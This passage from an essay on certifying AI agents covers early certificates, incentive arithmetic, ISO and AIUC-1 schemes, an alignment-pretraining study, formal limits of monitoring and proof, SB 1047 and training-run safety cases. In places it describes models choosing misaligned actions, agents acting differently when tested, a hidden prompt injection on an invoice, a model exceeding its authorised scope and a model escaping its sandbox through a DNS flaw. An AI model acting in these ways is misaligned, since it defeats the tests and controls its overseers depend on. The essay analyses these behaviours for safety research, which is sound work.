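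The drug model becomes workable once training is over. Suppose the finished agent has a 70% chance of having P and the trials will take four months. A safe agent would save the customer $10,000 a month, and an unsafe one would cost it $20,000 a month. The expected benefit of starting at once is $28,000. The expected harm is $24,000, plus $6,000 for each month the agent keeps running after failing the trials. So the customer should start early only if it can disconnect the agent within about three weeks of a failure. It can probably do that if its own staff control the agent's access, but not if the contract lets the company contest the result first, as Covis did.

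## When being certified helps to produce the safety property

The rule for early grants assumes that the grant doesn't change p, the chance that the property is real. That was true of Makena, but the invoice company could argue that its case is different. A certificate in March would let it sign the customer, hire two test engineers with the income and finish the agent by July. Without the certificate, it may run out of money in May. A certifier who waits for safety property P before granting might therefore prevent the agent from ever having it.

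### A false belief that comes true

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton describes how a belief can make itself true. His example is the Last National Bank, a sound bank that fails in 1932. (He made the bank up, as the handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) points out.) One Wednesday, a rumour that the bank can't pay its debts brings an unusual number of factory workers to its counters. Even a sound bank can't repay all its depositors at once, because it lends out most of their money. The queue alarms other depositors, who join it, and by the end of Thursday the bank really is insolvent.

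Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false definition of a situation that leads people to behave in a way that makes it true. His example is a disaster, but a favourable falsehood can work the same way. For example, the claim "this agent is safe" may be false in March but true by July if customers believe it and pay, and the company spends the money on testing.

The depositors' belief doesn't make a bank insolvent by itself, unlike the acceptance that makes Searle's banknote money. The depositors have to take their money out first, and something can interrupt them. For example, the president might borrow enough cash by Wednesday noon to pay everyone. Strong banks often survive runs, and most of the banks that runs destroy were already weak. Similarly, months of hiring, testing and retraining come between the certificate and P, and any of these can go wrong. The certificate may help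 cause P, but it doesn't make the agent safe on the day the certifier signs it.

Merton warns that the prophet will cite the outcome as proof of having been right all along. A certifier could make the same mistake. Suppose it certifies all 100 applicants without examining them. Sixty of their agents would have become safe anyway, and contracts won with the certificates let another 20 companies finish making theirs safe. Eighty per cent of the certified agents are now safe, and the certifier may conclude that it's a good judge of companies, even though it didn't assess any of them. A customer would still be right to expect more of a certified agent than of an uncertified one, but she couldn't use the certificates to choose between two applicants. To measure how much its certificates help, the certifier would have to refuse some applicants at random and compare the results.

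Deposit insurance is probably the best example of a status that helped to produce the safety it described. Merton reports that an average of 2,276 American banks a year suspended operations around the crash of 1929. In the twelve years after Congress set up federal deposit insurance and passed other banking laws, the average was 28. Depositors who know they will get their money back have no reason to rush to withdraw it, so calling a bank insured makes it less likely to fail. The comparison exaggerates the effect of insurance, because the economy also recovered and many weak banks had already closed. Depositors were also relying on a fund that would pay them, and without it the insured label would have worked only until the first bank failed.

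### Trust given in advance

A person can also become reliable because somebody relies on him. *Therapeutic trust* (Carter, 2022) gives the example of an uncle choosing a house-sitter for the weekend. He could ask a dependable friend, but he asks his 16-year-old nephew, who has little track record, hoping the responsibility will make the boy more dependable. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust and have discussed it since Horsburgh's *The ethics of trust* (1960). *Trust, hope and empowerment* (McGeer, 2008) describes how one person's hope can strengthen another's ability to live up to it.

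Philosophers disagree about whether this is really trust. Pamela Hieronymi thinks full trust requires believing the other person will come through, and that the nephew could fairly complain, "You don't really trust me." Carter replies that the nephew could just as well thank his uncle for trusting him without that belief.

A certifier can't stay neutral in this way about whether the agent is reliable. The uncle hands over his keys without telling the neighbours that the boy is reliable, but a certifier who issues a safety certificate is telling the customer that the agent is. If the certifier doesn't believe it, issuing the certificate is insincere, however kind the motive. The certifier would also be risking the customer's money, whereas the uncle is risking his own plants. The customer is better placed to give therapeutic trust, because she can let the agent pay a few small invoices, knowing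 that it is unfinished.

She can also protect herself while doing so. Carter argues that a parent who lends a teenager the car and buys extra insurance is still showing therapeutic trust. The insurance limits the damage if the teenager fails. Sending other people along for the drive would be different, because it makes failure less likely. For the invoice agent, a daily limit on payments would work like the insurance, and an employee who approves every payment like the companions in the car.

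The nephew may water the plants simply because he doesn't want to let his uncle down. Some of the company's engineers may feel the same about a customer who took a chance on them. But the engineers don't set the budget, and a certifier can't assume that the people who do will act out of gratitude.

### When the holder will do the work

The alternative is to make the work worth the company's while. Let c be the cost of making the agent safe, V the value of keeping the certificate, and q the extra chance of losing it if the company doesn't do the work. Skipping the work saves c but costs q × V on average, so a company that cares only about money will do the work if

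q × V > c

Suppose the work costs $40,000 and the certificate is worth $100,000. If q is 0.3, skipping the work saves the company $40,000 and costs it $30,000 on average, so it skips the work. If q is 0.5, skipping costs $50,000 on average, so the company does the work. The company breaks even when q is 0.4.

For q to reach 0.5, the certifier has to do several things well. If it rechecks 80% of agents, catches 90% of the unsafe ones it rechecks, and withdraws 70% of the certificates that it should, q is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 0.50. This assumes that companies that do the work always keep their certificates. If the certifier withdraws only 40%, q falls to about 0.29 and companies no longer gain by doing the work, even though the tests are as good as before. For the seals that TRUSTe renewed without a review, q must have been close to zero. In Gujarat, by contrast, truthful audits raised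 the chance that a dirty factory would face a penalty, and factories polluted less.

A company that has to pass a test before it gets a certificate also has a reason to do the work, often a stronger one, so the condition doesn't by itself favour granting early. Suppose the customer's contract pays 1 a month for ten months. If it starts in March, the company has collected 4 before the July test, and only 6 depends on the result. With q at 0.5, skipping the work costs 3 on average, which is less than the 4 it saves. If the contract starts in July, after the test, all 10 depends on passing, and skipping the work costs 5 on average, which is more than it saves.

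So the best argument for an early grant is that it could fund the work. A company that can't find $40,000 won't do the work at any value of q, and a certificate that brings in customers might pay for it. But the company doesn't need a certificate to raise the money. A bank might lend it the $40,000 against a signed contract that starts only when the agent passes. The loan would pay for the engineers, the company would still get nothing from the contract unless the agent passed, and the unfinished agent would be kept away from the customer's account.

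Certification can also make a holder relax. Before it has the certificate, a company may test hard because that is the only way to get one. Afterwards, q depends on how closely the certifier keeps checking. If q drops from 0.6 to 0.1, the same company with the same costs will stop work. Merton describes a counterpart to his main idea, the "suicidal prophecy", which fails to come true because it changes people's behaviour. A certifier might correctly judge in March that the agent is on course to have P by July, and the company might then move its engineers to another product. The customer may relax too, and stop checking the payments for mistakes.

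### What certification did to factories and companies

Statistics can partly answer whether certificate holders improve or relax. ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management systems, offers some of the closest evidence because its certificates can come before the result that outsiders want. Potoski and Prakash explain in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005) that a facility has to review its environmental practices, make people responsible for them and plan how to correct problems. It doesn't have to show that it now obeys pollution law more often. Much as with the undertaking rule, the management system counts as evidence of a commitment to do so.

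The value of q seemed low. The standard required yearly audits but apparently had no way to punish members who fell short. Setting up a system and having it audited cost $25,000 to over $100,000 per facility. In return, members mostly got a good reputation. One state official called ISO 14001 the "gold standard" of its kind, though he added that very few regulators would pass a certified facility without further scrutiny.

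Potoski and Prakash studied 3,709 American facilities subject to clean-air law, 151 of which were certified by the end of 2001. They counted the months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed each facility as out of compliance. Facilities choose whether to get certified, and those that do may differ from the rest in ways that also affect compliance. To adjust for this, Potoski and Prakash first estimated each facility's chance of getting certified from its size, emissions, past violations, inspections and surroundings, and then used that estimate in measuring the effect of certification.

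They found that certification cut the time a facility spent out of compliance by 7.7 percentage points, which they round to about 25 days a year. Before adjustment, the gap was only 1.1 points, with certified facilities out of compliance 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%. Most of the estimated effect comes from the adjustments, which imply that the certified facilities would have been out of compliance about 19% of the time without certification. That is possible, since facilities with middling records and those that inspectors visited often were the most likely to join. But the size of the effect is only as reliable as the statistical model.

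The model assumes that emissions affect compliance only by making a facility more or less likely to join the certification programme. Potoski and Prakash defend this assumption by arguing that clean-air rules mostly prescribe equipment and paperwork, not amounts of pollution. The result didn't depend on the assumption, and certified facilities also complied better in simpler models. But Potoski and Prakash couldn't tell which other voluntary programmes the facilities had joined, so those programmes may explain some of the difference in compliance.

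*Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005), a companion study of over 3,000 facilities, found that those certified to ISO 14001 also cut their emissions more than uncertified ones. But Responsible Care, a chemical-industry scheme that also required management systems, didn't appear to reduce its members' emissions when Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied it in 2000. Potoski and Prakash suspect that outside audits explain ISO 14001's success, but they have no direct evidence.

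The results for ISO 9001, a quality management standard, are more about business than safety. *How the ISO 9001 Standard for Quality Management Systems Affects Employees* (Levine and Toffel, 2008) compared adopters with similar non-adopters in a sample of nearly 1,000 California companies. Adopters were far less likely to go out of business, and the survivors' sales, jobs and pay grew faster. Injury rates, the outcome nearest to safety, fell only slightly, and the total cost of injuries didn't fall.

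Levine and Toffel matched companies that had similar probabilities of adopting the standard, which they calculated from each company's earlier record, including its injury costs over the previous two years. This accounts for differences that appear in the data, but not for unrecorded ones. For example, if a manager adopted ISO 9001 because she expected large new orders, the growth would have come anyway.

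Even if these estimates are right, they probably overstate the benefit of granting a certificate early. A certified factory had already set up its management system and passed an audit, and that work, rather than the certificate, may have improved its compliance. The studies compare certified organisations with uncertified ones, so they measure the effect of earning a certificate together with the effect of holding it. The invoice company could benefit only from holding its certificate, because it would not have earned it.

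### Training a model on descriptions of good behaviour

A description of an AI system can also come true in another way, because language models learn from text and some of that text is about AI. If most of that text describes machines that deceive people, a model might learn that AIs behave this way. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters.

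The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text with most of the discussion of AI removed. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus synthetic news articles, research papers, science fiction and other documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's synthetic documents described AI systems that misbehaved when the stakes were high, and the other's described systems that considered misbehaving and decided against it.

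The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents, to show whether any effect would carry over. The models chose the misaligned action, the one that went against their developers' intentions, this often:

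| What the model read | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples made much more difference than the bad ones, and only their effect carried over to the new scenarios. That effect also lasted after all four models went through the same further training, of the kind that turns a text predictor into an assistant. With an added instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model that had read ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the one with good examples 9%. The model with bad examples ended up better than the ordinary one, so the harmful effect of those examples didn't last.

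Tice and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between two printed answers, as their models did, is much easier than behaving well through a long task with real tools. Their models were also far smaller than the leading ones, and the further training was simple. The researchers could do only one run of each kind, so they don't know how much the results would vary by chance. They warn developers not to conclude that this method alone makes a system robustly safe.

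The experiment didn't test certificates, and it gives little reason to think that a certificate would have the same effect. Each of the 2,671 scenarios had about 2,800 documents on good behaviour, many of which explained why the AI had rejected the alternative. A certificate for the invoice agent would be a single entry in a register, with no example of how to handle an invoice, and the agent might never read it. The models changed because they were trained on several billion words of new text, and somebody had to write the software, generate the documents and pay for the computers. A certificate could at most give a developer a reason to do this work.

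### Work that nobody knows how to do

Factories that wanted to obey clean-air law could buy the equipment it prescribed. The invoice company is in a similar position with P, because its engineers can write a check that compares every payment with the customer's list of approved accounts. In both cases, the business mainly needs a reason to spend the money.

Sometimes the holder is willing to spend the money but doesn't know what to spend it on. The incentive condition then fails, and no certifier can fix that. Suppose the best available work would raise an agent's chance of having the property from 5% to 10%. Even if the certifier tests every agent perfectly and withdraws every certificate it should, q is only 0.05, because a company that does the work will probably lose its certificate too. With c at 4, V would have to exceed 80 to make the work worthwhile, and nine out of ten companies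 that did it would still fail.

Raising V that far also makes other ways of keeping the certificate more attractive. The company could train the agent on questions like those in the test, or hire lawyers to dispute the result, as Covis did with Makena. Either might cost less and raise its chance of keeping the certificate by more than five percentage points.

The risk of losing a valuable certificate that an agent will never deceive its supervisors would give the developer a strong reason to eliminate deception, but the developer would still have to find out how. After all their training, the best of Tice and colleagues' models still chose the misaligned action in 9% of the scenarios that had matching training documents.

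## What AI certificates attest today

The certificates that AI companies can get today claim much less than that an agent will never deceive its supervisors. Suppose the invoice agent has finished training. The company could now seek any of these:

| Document | What the assessor examines | What it claims | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The company's policies, records and staff | The company manages its AI work as the standard requires | Three years, with yearly reviews |
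| AIUC-1 certificate | The safeguards around one agent, and its response to attacks | The agent and its safeguards met AIUC's requirements | 12 months, with new tests at least every three months |
| Outside test report | One version of the agent | That version got this result on these tasks | No set period |
| Mathematical proof | The program and its weights | No input change below a stated size can alter a stated decision | Until somebody changes the program |

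Each of these could be accurate even if the agent regularly paid the wrong people.

### The company's management

Anthropic's certificate is for ISO/IEC 42001, whose text is reproduced in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024). The standard requires an organisation to write an AI policy, assess the risks of its systems, choose measures to reduce them and keep records of all this. The organisation must also assess how its systems could affect individuals and society, including through foreseeable misuse.

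Auditors check whether the organisation has such a management system and uses it. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, the main audit takes from three to more than nine days, during which auditors read documents and meet the people responsible for the system and its controls. Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework* explains that shorter audits follow in the second and third years, and then a full one for a new certificate.

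The standard doesn't set a maximum failure rate for an agent. Each organisation decides which risks are acceptable. It can omit safeguards on the standard's list if it documents a justification, and its own management approves the remaining risk. Suppose the invoice company decides to accept one misdirected payment in 1,000. It has to consider the law and the consequences for other people, but it chooses the number. If it records its reasons and meets the standard's other requirements, it can get the certificate with an agent that fails a hundred times as often as the safety property P allows.

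Cihon and colleagues use the term "means-ends decoupling" for a scheme that enforces its criteria properly but doesn't achieve its purpose. Whether the term applies here depends on the certificate's purpose. If customers want evidence that somebody in the company is responsible for AI risks and writes them down, the certificate provides it. Cihon and colleagues also see an advantage in certifying governance, because technical criteria go out of date as AI changes.

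The invoice company could have earned this certificate honestly in March because, like a certificate for its training plan, it would have covered something that already existed. The auditors could have inspected the risk assessments for the training under way. The same is true of EN 18286, a European standard for managing the quality of AI work.

A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets rules for the certifiers. Its final draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) bars certifiers from advising the clients they certify on how to manage AI, or recommending specific solutions to them. The draft also requires certifiers to carry insurance or an equivalent, but a note specifies that this is "not product liability". The insurance is for damage that results when an organisation breaches its obligations under ISO/IEC 42001. A customer whose agent had sent $50,000 to a stranger couldn't assume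 that the certifier's policy would cover the loss.

### The safeguards around one agent

AIUC-1, the scheme behind ElevenLabs's certificate, comes closer to what an agent does. Its more than 50 controls cover risks such as prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text the agent will read. For the invoice agent, that might be an instruction to use a new account number, written in white text on a supplier's invoice.

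Sensiba, an audit firm provisionally accredited for AIUC-1, says that an auditor reviews the agent's production code, settings and logs, and that the agent is tested with thousands of hostile prompts before AIUC issues a certificate. BSI offers the part of the audit that covers policies, processes and operational controls. To keep the certificate, the holder must repeat the technical tests at least every three months, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*.

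This is much better evidence about the agent than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit provides. But an agent that resists every hostile prompt may still misread ordinary invoices, and its certificate would still be accurate. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out that vendors can meet some of the requirements about safety and society with documents alone. The framework also doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor chooses which agent, tools and data the audit covers. If the auditors examined an agent that could only draft payments, and a customer buys a version that can send them, the certificate doesn't cover the version she bought.

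AIUC also helps companies pass. Schellman, the first auditor AIUC accredited, says certification usually takes four to eight weeks. In that time, AIUC's staff look for gaps in the company's safeguards, work with the company to close them, and then run the tests. ISO/IEC 42006 forbids the certifiers it covers from giving such help. The help probably makes agents safer, and it comes before the certificate, so the certificate isn't granted early. But staff who have just helped fix an agent would like to find that the fix worked, and a company that knows what the tests cover may fix only that.

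### What test results leave open

A test report records only that one version of an agent got a certain result on certain tasks. Since this is a claim about the past, it stays true, but it becomes less useful as the agent and its work change.

Even a test's result can depend on how the testers score it. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This is called the model's time horizon. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. Based on the same 1,353 runs, its time horizon is about 55 minutes if it has to succeed half the time and 20 minutes if it has to succeed 80% of the time. For a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, METR gave three different time horizons in June 2026, depending on the scoring,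 and didn't consider them robust.

P has a similar problem. Suppose the invoice agent makes 300,000 test payments and sends six of them to accounts that the customer hasn't approved, but the bank returns the money the same day. If those six count as failures, the failure rate is 2 in 100,000 and the agent fails; otherwise the rate is zero. The certifier needs to decide before the test whether such payments count as failures, because afterwards everyone will know which answer suits the company.

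A system may also behave differently during a test. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars whose software detected the official emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. An AI agent could learn similar behaviour in training without anyone programming it. If the test invoices all came from made-up suppliers with tidy formatting, the agent could learn to take more care with invoices like that. The certifier's log would look the same for this agent as for one that was always careful. Their weights would differ, but people can't yet reliably predict a model's behaviour from those billions of numbers.

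More logs of the same kind wouldn't settle the matter. Li and colleagues prove that if two runs of a system leave identical internal records, but the system kept to its goal in only one of them, no monitor that reads only those records can classify both correctly. Their example is a coding agent that reaches its target through an alias, a name that a hidden table links to a particular service. The invoice agent might likewise record that it paid "Smith Ltd", while a hidden table links that name to an account number. If a thief has changed the table, the money goes to the thief, but the agent's log is the same. A second monitor that reads the same log doesn't help. The certifier needs information from outside the log, such as the bank's record of where the money went.

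Tests can also miss conditions that matter later. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which several models did equally well on test data that resembled their training data but behaved differently in stress tests that simulated real use. In other experiments, agents that had learned to navigate kept that skill when their surroundings changed, but headed for the wrong goal.

Despite these limits, a bad test result can be a good reason to withhold a status. For example, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model hadn't reliably stayed within the scope OpenAI had authorised. Overstepping limits in a test is concerning even if the model may have recognised the test. A good result is harder to interpret, because a model that is careful only under observation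 would also produce it. However, OpenAI made the Astra decision itself, and no outside certifier had the power to make it.

### What a proof can guarantee

For some narrow properties, a certifier can replace tests with a proof. The usual example is robustness to small changes in the input.

Suppose the company adds a simple filter that scores each invoice for signs of fraud. It takes three measurements, *a*, *b* and *c*, and computes

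score = 3*a* − 2*b* + *c*

The filter holds an invoice for a person to look at if its score is above zero. One fraudulent invoice scores 0.9. A forger can change each measurement by at most 0.1, which lowers the score by at most 0.1 × (3 + 2 + 1), or 0.6. The score stays at 0.3 or higher, so the filter still holds the invoice. This one calculation covers all of the infinitely many changes the forger could make within that limit.

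A neural network passes numbers through many layers of such sums. A program can calculate the range of values each number could take, then use those ranges to calculate the ranges in the next layer. If every value in the final range leads to the same decision, no change of the permitted size can alter that decision. The ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, so the program may fail to find a proof even when the network is robust, and it must then report the result as inconclusive.

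The guarantee applies only to changes of the stated size. If the forger can change each measurement by 0.2, he can lower the score by 1.2, and the invoice may get through. The guarantee can also apply to a wrong decision. If another fraudulent invoice scores −0.9, the same calculation proves that no small change will make the filter stop it. Li and colleagues observe that when a computer can check every output against a specification, the remaining risk is that the specification differs from what people intended. Here the specification requires only that the decision stay the same, but the customer wants it to be right.

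If a certificate rests on a proof about particular weights, granting it early would be easy to expose. The weights don't exist until training ends, so a certificate signed before then would have no proof attached. Once the weights exist, anyone who has them can check the proof by redoing the calculation.

### Why no general method can certify an agent's whole future

A customer might hope for proof of a stronger claim, that the agent will keep to its goal for as long as it runs. Li and colleagues prove that no general procedure can determine this for every AI system from its description. Like Franco and Gershenson's theorem, theirs depends on the halting problem, but it is about systems that keep acting step by step without end. The agent in their proof starts with the right goal and, at each step, runs one more instruction of some program in the background. If the program ever finishes,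 the agent permanently switches to a wrong goal. So it keeps the right goal forever exactly when the program never finishes, which no procedure can determine for every program.

A panel of automated certifiers couldn't do it either, because one computer could do the work of the whole panel. The theorem also doesn't imply that human certifiers would succeed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who thinks people can do what automated certifiers can't needs a separate argument. Their main reason for keeping people involved is that people have the authority to set and revise an AI system's goals.

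There are several ways around the theorem, and most useful certificates take at least one of them:

- *A bounded period.* To find out whether one of these agents keeps its goal for a million steps, a certifier can simulate a million steps. This works because the agents in the proof are deterministic and their surroundings are fixed. Nobody knows next month's invoices in advance, so our certifier would still have to rely on samples.
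- *A restricted class of systems.* Suppose the invoice agent can reach the bank only through a short program that compares each account number with the customer's approved list and rejects the rest. The certifier can ignore the agent's weights and check that program. If it is correct and nobody can bypass it or tamper with the list, the agent will never pay an unlisted account, however badly it reasons. (It could still pay a listed supplier twice.)
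- *Permission to say "don't know".* A certifier who may leave hard cases undecided can be right about all the others.
- *Probabilities.* The theorem doesn't rule out estimates of a failure rate such as P.

Anyone who watches one of the agents in the proof will see the switch if it happens, but if it never happens, the observer can never declare the agent safe for good. So a certifier may be able to learn when to withdraw a certificate without ever being able to issue a permanent one. This is a good argument for conditional certificates that expire or can be revoked, as long as the first wrong action isn't a catastrophe.

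The right length for the period depends largely on how often the developer changes the agent. Li and colleagues have a formula for how many steps an agent should take between checks, and it works just as well for updates. Let *p* be the chance that an update preserves the safety property, given that the earlier ones did, and let *τ* be the lowest acceptable chance that every update since the last test has preserved it. The largest number of updates between tests is then

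*L* = ln *τ* ÷ ln *p*, rounded down

Suppose the company updates the invoice agent every week. The values of *p* below are invented:

| Chance that an update preserves P | All preserve it for 13 weeks | All preserve it for 52 weeks | Most updates between tests, for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 51% | 7% | 2 |
| 99% | 88% | 59% | 10 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 105 |

With quarterly tests, such as those for AIUC-1, a customer could be fairly sure that the agent still had P at the end of the quarter if *p* were 99.9%, but the chance would be little better than even if *p* were 95%. At 95%, a yearly test would be nearly useless. The true chance that the agent has P is somewhat higher, because a later update may repair what an earlier one broke. A developer could estimate *p* by repeating the acceptance test after each update for a few months. Without that estimate, a validity period of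 a year is chosen mostly for convenience.

### What a certificate should claim

AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), an opinion piece from a Dutch research programme, takes the most sceptical position on AI certificates. It argues that certifying frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, is ineffective and dangerous. Software becomes unsafe when it is too complex for anyone to understand what it should and shouldn't do, because then nobody can vouch for its quality. Harm also comes from how a model interacts with people and other systems, which testing the model alone can't capture. Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology concludes that a "safe frontier model" is a contradiction in terms. AlgoSoc adds that certificates would help companies keep their products secret.

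I find the argument persuasive against a certificate that calls a model safe without specifying its use. It is much weaker against certifying the invoice agent inside one customer's payment system, where somebody can write down what the agent should do. AlgoSoc itself recommends the system safety methods that engineers developed for nuclear power and aviation, and regulators in both industries grant approvals. The nuclear regulator that licensed Vogtle approved a whole plant at a particular site, with its own list of tests.

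AlgoSoc's other evidence is a 2008 scandal. When peanuts from the Peanut Corporation of America tested positive for salmonella, its chief executive told staff to retest until they got a negative result. Nine people died, although the company's peanuts had gone through a certification system. Even if a test detects contamination 80% of the time, a company that tests a contaminated batch ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one negative result to show its customers. AI developers could also retest until they pass, because a language model often gives different answers to the same prompt. A certifier can prevent this by running the tests itself, or by requiring the company to register each run in advance and report all the results. So the case is a strong objection to letting applicants choose which results to submit, but a weaker one to certification in general.

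Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, would keep certificates but limit them to claims about what people can feasibly know, given the state of the science. They doubt that anyone can put a useful bound on the chance that an agent will ever break a safety rule, and warn that a certificate could therefore give its readers a false sense of security. Their examples of suitable claims include which tools an agent can use, how much it may do without human approval, and how it handles sensitive information.

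The claims a certifier can check may not be the ones a customer cares about. "An employee approves every payment" is easy to verify, but employees who see hundreds of correct payments a day may stop reading them. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than the better of the two alone. Chan and colleagues accept that more human oversight doesn't necessarily make an agent more trustworthy. Still, some checkable claims are very useful. "The agent cannot pay an account outside the approved list" gives the invoice customer most of what she wanted from P, and a certifier can establish it by inspecting the program in front of the bank.

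Chan and colleagues also want customers to be able to verify that a certificate belongs to the agent they are dealing with. They distinguish an agent from an instance of it, which has its own user, memory, tools and history. Two customers may run the same version of the invoice agent, but only one with the approved-list program in place. A certificate for "version 4.2" would then be accurate for only one of the two instances, and relying on it for the other would be dangerous.

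*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes grading the evidence with four AI Assurance Levels, which range from an audit of a system over a limited time to continuous verification designed to withstand deception. Auditors need more access to a company's private information to reach the higher levels. Grading the evidence fits well with limiting the claims, since a certificate could state both a claim and a level. For a low level, the auditor might have read a description of the approved-list program, and for a higher one, examined the code in use and tried to get around it.

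However, a level is useful only alongside the claim it applies to. A customer who sees "Level 3" on one agent and "Level 1" on another may choose the first, even if its certificate covers data storage and the other's covers payments. A scheme would also be taking a risk if it awarded its highest level before auditors could reliably detect deception, because it would be certifying a property that nobody yet knew how to measure.

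## Approvals and risk designations given before an AI system is finished

A bill that California senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024 would have allowed AI developers to certify a property of models they hadn't yet trained.

### Certifying a model before training it

The first version of California's Senate Bill 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and others of similar ability. Before training one, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which meant it could reasonably exclude that the model would have a hazardous capability, or come close to having one, even after outsiders had modified it. Hazardous capabilities included enabling someone to cause mass casualties with a biological weapon, or to do $500 million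 of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer would then certify its conclusion to a new state office under penalty of perjury and give its reasons.

Under the bill, a developer could make the determination if the new model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than either a smaller model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities or another model that already had a determination. This inference is fair if dangerous skills come with general ability. But few companies pay for such a large training run to get a worse model than one that already exists, so this evidence was strongest for the least important models. A chain of comparisons couldn't help either, because if model B is weaker than A and C is weaker than B, C is also weaker than A. For anything stronger than A, a developer would have needed other evidence, such as tests on a finished model.

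A developer that couldn't make the determination could still train the model, but it had to protect the model from theft, build a way to shut it down, write a safety protocol, and hold off on training if an unreasonable risk remained. After training, it had to test the model for hazardous capabilities. A developer that had made the determination was exempt from that test, so an early determination removed the check most likely to show that the determination was wrong.

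The bill gave no protection to a developer that relied on an unreasonable determination, and reasonableness depended partly on what others had found out by the time of release. Suppose a developer made its determination in March, and in June a competitor discovered that models of the same size could help design pathogens. If the developer ignored this and released its model in August, its March determination might no longer have protected it.

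By the next month, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the bill also had a rule for honest mistakes. A developer would count as compliant if it reported its error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it met the other requirements. But a developer that didn't have to test its model might have had no way of noticing the error in that time.

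The marked-up text in *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024) shows that amendments in April made the determination optional and renamed it a "limited duty exemption". The new name was more accurate because it described what the developer would gain and didn't suggest that somebody had found the model safe, though the exemption still depended on a claim about a model that nobody had trained.

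The exemption stayed in the bill until June. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis of the bill and of the committee's amendments, called it confusing to assess a model "before it exists". It quoted the California Chamber of Commerce, which saw a "catch-22" in which a developer had to train a model to test it, but couldn't train it until it had made a determination that required testing. The Chamber was right that nobody can test an untrained model, but wrong that the bill would have stopped training altogether, since developers without the exemption could train under the safeguards. The committee also objected that the bill treated models above a certain size as inherently risky, so it made little sense to exempt some of them from all the requirements that followed.

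Under the committee's version, a developer would write a safety protocol before training, specifying the tests for whether the finished model was acceptable and the conditions for shutting it down. After training, the developer would assess the model before using or releasing it. From 2028, it would also need a certificate of compliance from an accredited outside auditor. The developer would still have to make one forecast before training, because the protocol had to give reasonable assurance that the developer wouldn't produce a model with an unreasonable risk of causing catastrophic harm.

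The final text of the *California Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* still required a shutdown capability and a written protocol before training. The governor vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, according to Tech Policy Press.

### A safety case for a training run

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes a rule for the company's own models while they are still in training. It calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores.) Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI describes that as an aspiration. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that the guidelines don't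 cover later use of the model, inside or outside the company.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, tie safety cases to the decision to deploy a system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends them to decisions about developing one, which includes training it. The people who write a case for a training run don't have the finished model, but they can make claims about several other things:

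- *The equipment.* "This sandbox has no route to the internet." A sandbox is a closed environment for running programs, and engineers can inspect it today.
- *The latest saved version.* "In these tests, Tuesday's version didn't try to cheat." This is an ordinary test report.
- *The procedure.* "If nobody answers a priority alert in time, the run stops." Staff can trigger an alert and see what happens.
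- *The next version.* "If it tries to get out, the sandbox will hold it and the monitors will notice."

The last claim is the hardest to support, and the case depends on it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies heavily on sandboxes and monitoring during training because it can't yet count on the model to behave as intended. But whether a sandbox holds depends on the model inside it. OpenAI tests its sandboxes by having teams of its strongest models try to escape, but a model in training may become better at escaping than any of them. On 20 September 2026, a model in training used a flaw in the configuration of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

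There is good reason to require a new safety case before a training run continues, not only before it starts. The developer can then repeat the escape tests with the latest saved version, so the claim about the sandbox has to hold only until the next round of tests. The model could still improve sharply between rounds.

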